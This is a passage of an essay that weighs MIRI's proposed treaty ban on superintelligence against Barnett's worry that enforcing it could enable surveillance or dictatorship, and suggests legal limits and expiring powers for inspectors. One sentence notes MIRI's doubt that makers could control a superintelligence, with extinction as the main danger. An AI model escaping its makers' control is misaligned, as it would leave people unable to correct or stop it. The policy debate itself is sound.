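The comparison is persuasive against an unrestricted race. A government that tracks AI chips still has courts, elections or rivals to contend with, whereas the owners of an obedient superintelligence might not. The comparison is less persuasive against the licences and insurance that Barnett prefers, which would also bring some oversight. It also assumes that the makers of a superintelligence could control it, which MIRI doubts. By MIRI's own reasoning, then, the main danger of a race is extinction rather than dictatorship.

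A temporary ban also only postpones the problem of who controls superintelligence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would lead to a lasting dictatorship if companies built it now, and a 5% chance that the powers used to enforce a ban would lead to one first. The ban lowers the total risk only if governments use the time to cut the danger from superintelligence itself to about 5%. Good laws on who may control such systems might achieve that, but waiting alone would not.

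The safeguards in MIRI's plan are also weaker than they sound. The United States and China would be the first two governments in control, and China is already authoritarian. Countries outside the treaty could not own chips that might contribute to superintelligence, so the two governments would have considerable power over everyone else. Existing American surveillance is also a somewhat worrying precedent, since Congress has repeatedly renewed Section 702 despite complaints about its misuse.

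The strength of Barnett's objection depends mostly on how long the ban lasts. In the first decade, inspectors could concentrate on large data centres, chip factories and a few thousand specialists, which would be intrusive for those involved but would not amount to a police state. The danger comes later, when better methods let small groups train forbidden systems on ordinary computers, because even MIRI would not want to monitor those.

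Governments could therefore write limits on enforcement into the original law, for example by forbidding inspectors to search home computers or read private messages. They could also make the surveillance powers expire every few years unless legislators renewed them, while leaving the ban itself in force. If the ban later became impossible to enforce within those limits, legislators would have to choose openly between weakening it and expanding the powers. Some illegal projects would probably escape detection in the meantime. That might be acceptable if those projects were small, but not if one of them could build a superintelligence.
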